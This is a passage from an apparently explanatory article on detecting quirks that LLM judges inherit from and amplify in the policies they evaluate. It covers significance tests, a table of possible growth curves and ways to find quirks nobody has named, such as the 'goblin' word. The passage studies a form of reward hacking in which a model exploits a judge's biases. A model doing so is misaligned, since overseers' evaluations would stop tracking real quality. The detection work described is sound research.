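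The rise may also be due to chance. With 1,000 pairs per judge, the standard error is again about 0.09 if the two results are independent, and the rise is only 0.12. A rise of that size would equal two standard errors with about 2,200 pairs per judge.

Because both judges see the same pairs, the developer can also use McNemar's test, as the researchers did in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*. If $b$ verdicts switched toward the quirk and $d$ switched away from it, the test statistic is

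$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-d|-1)^2}{b+d}$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In 1,000 pairs, a rise from 55% to 58% means a net gain of 30 verdicts. If 100 switched toward the quirk and 70 away, the statistic is 4.9, which is significant. If 200 switched toward it and 170 away, it is only 2.3.

Even a significant rise doesn't prove runaway growth. The factor of 1.6 is the ratio of two preferences, but the loop gain is the ratio of one change in preference to the previous change, so estimating it takes at least three generations. The table shows three ways the preference could change after the same first step.

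| Generation | Each step half the last | Equal steps | Each step 25% larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| 2 | 59% | 61% | 62% |
| 3 | 60% | 64% | 66% |
| 4 | 61% | 67% | 71% |

The preference levels off at about 61% in the first case and runs away in the last. With 1,000 pairs, each percentage has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the three cases are hard to tell apart in generation 2 but fairly distinct by generation 4. Repeated measurement also shows whether the policy's use of the quirk grows as fast as the judge's preference for it.

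The judge's preference could also have strengthened because the developer changed the base model or training data. To rule this out, the developer can build judges from the old and new policies in the same way, as when measuring $\eta$. If the newer judge still reliably favors the quirk more than the older one does, the preference has changed through inheritance, although differences between the policies other than the quirk could be responsible.

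### Quirks that nobody has named

Matched pairs can only test for a quirk that someone has thought of. Shinoda and colleagues chose their five features in advance, and Ferrara and colleagues' formula corrects only the attributes a developer specifies. OpenAI included "goblin" in its checks because a researcher happened to notice the word.

A developer could search more broadly by comparing how often each word and phrase appears in successive policies' answers to the same prompts, then building matched pairs for those that increased most. This would probably have found the goblins. Testing 10,000 phrases at a 5% significance level would flag about 500 by chance alone, so the developer would need to confirm the results on new prompts. A gradual increase in reassurance could still go unnoticed if the model phrased it differently each time.

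Another option is to train a classifier to tell the old policy's answers from the new one's, as Li and colleagues did for three student models. If it succeeds, the answers have changed, even if nobody can yet say how. But the classifier would also detect real improvements, so people would have to read the answers and decide which changes were quirks. These readers should compare the new answers with ones from the original model and from human writers, because anyone who has used every version may have grown used to the quirk.
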